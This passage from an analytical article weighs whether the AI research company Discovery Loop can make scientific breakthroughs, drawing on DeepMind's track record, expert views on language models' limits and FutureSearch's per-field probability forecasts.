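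DeepMind's record also supports the opposite view. FutureSearch points out that AlphaFold could learn from more than 100,000 known protein structures, and that a regular blind contest measured its progress. DeepMind's weather models had decades of records to learn from. Other people had spent many years and a great deal of money collecting the data before DeepMind started. There was less to check GNoME's predictions against. It predicted millions of crystals, and independent researchers disputed how many were real.

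Discovery Loop's progress in a field depends more on whether someone has already gathered good data and agreed on a test than on whether the field is physical. It could make quick progress on weather or protein structure without owning any instruments, but it would have to collect much of the data itself to study how long a new solar material lasts.

Models may also be unable to produce the ideas that some challenges require. According to Yicai, co-founder Quoc Le has acknowledged that they are still not very good at proposing original ideas worth trying, and at first people and AI will come up with the company's research ideas together. In *LLMs can't jump*, as DeepTech describes it, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can generalize from data and draw conclusions from rules but can't yet invent a new framework, as Einstein did with general relativity. This is an argument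 rather than an experimental result, and it hardly affects Dean's subproblems, because improving a water filter, for example, doesn't require a new theory of physics.

FutureSearch estimated the chance that Discovery Loop would produce an independently recognized breakthrough by the end of 2028 if it made a given field its main application. The estimates were 21% for chip design, 17% for computer security, 9% for fusion and 7% for medicines. This order seems right, because computers can check more of the work in the fields with higher estimates.

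The percentages are less reliable. FutureSearch says they are probably too high to use for choosing a field, since the company would pick a field only if its early experiments there went well. FutureSearch has also underestimated the company before. It expected Discovery Loop to reach 20 employees besides the founders in about June 2027, but the company had roughly twice that many by December 2026. Hiring programmers quickly is much easier than discovering a drug, though. FutureSearch's median date for the company's first recognized contribution outside machine learning is October 2029.
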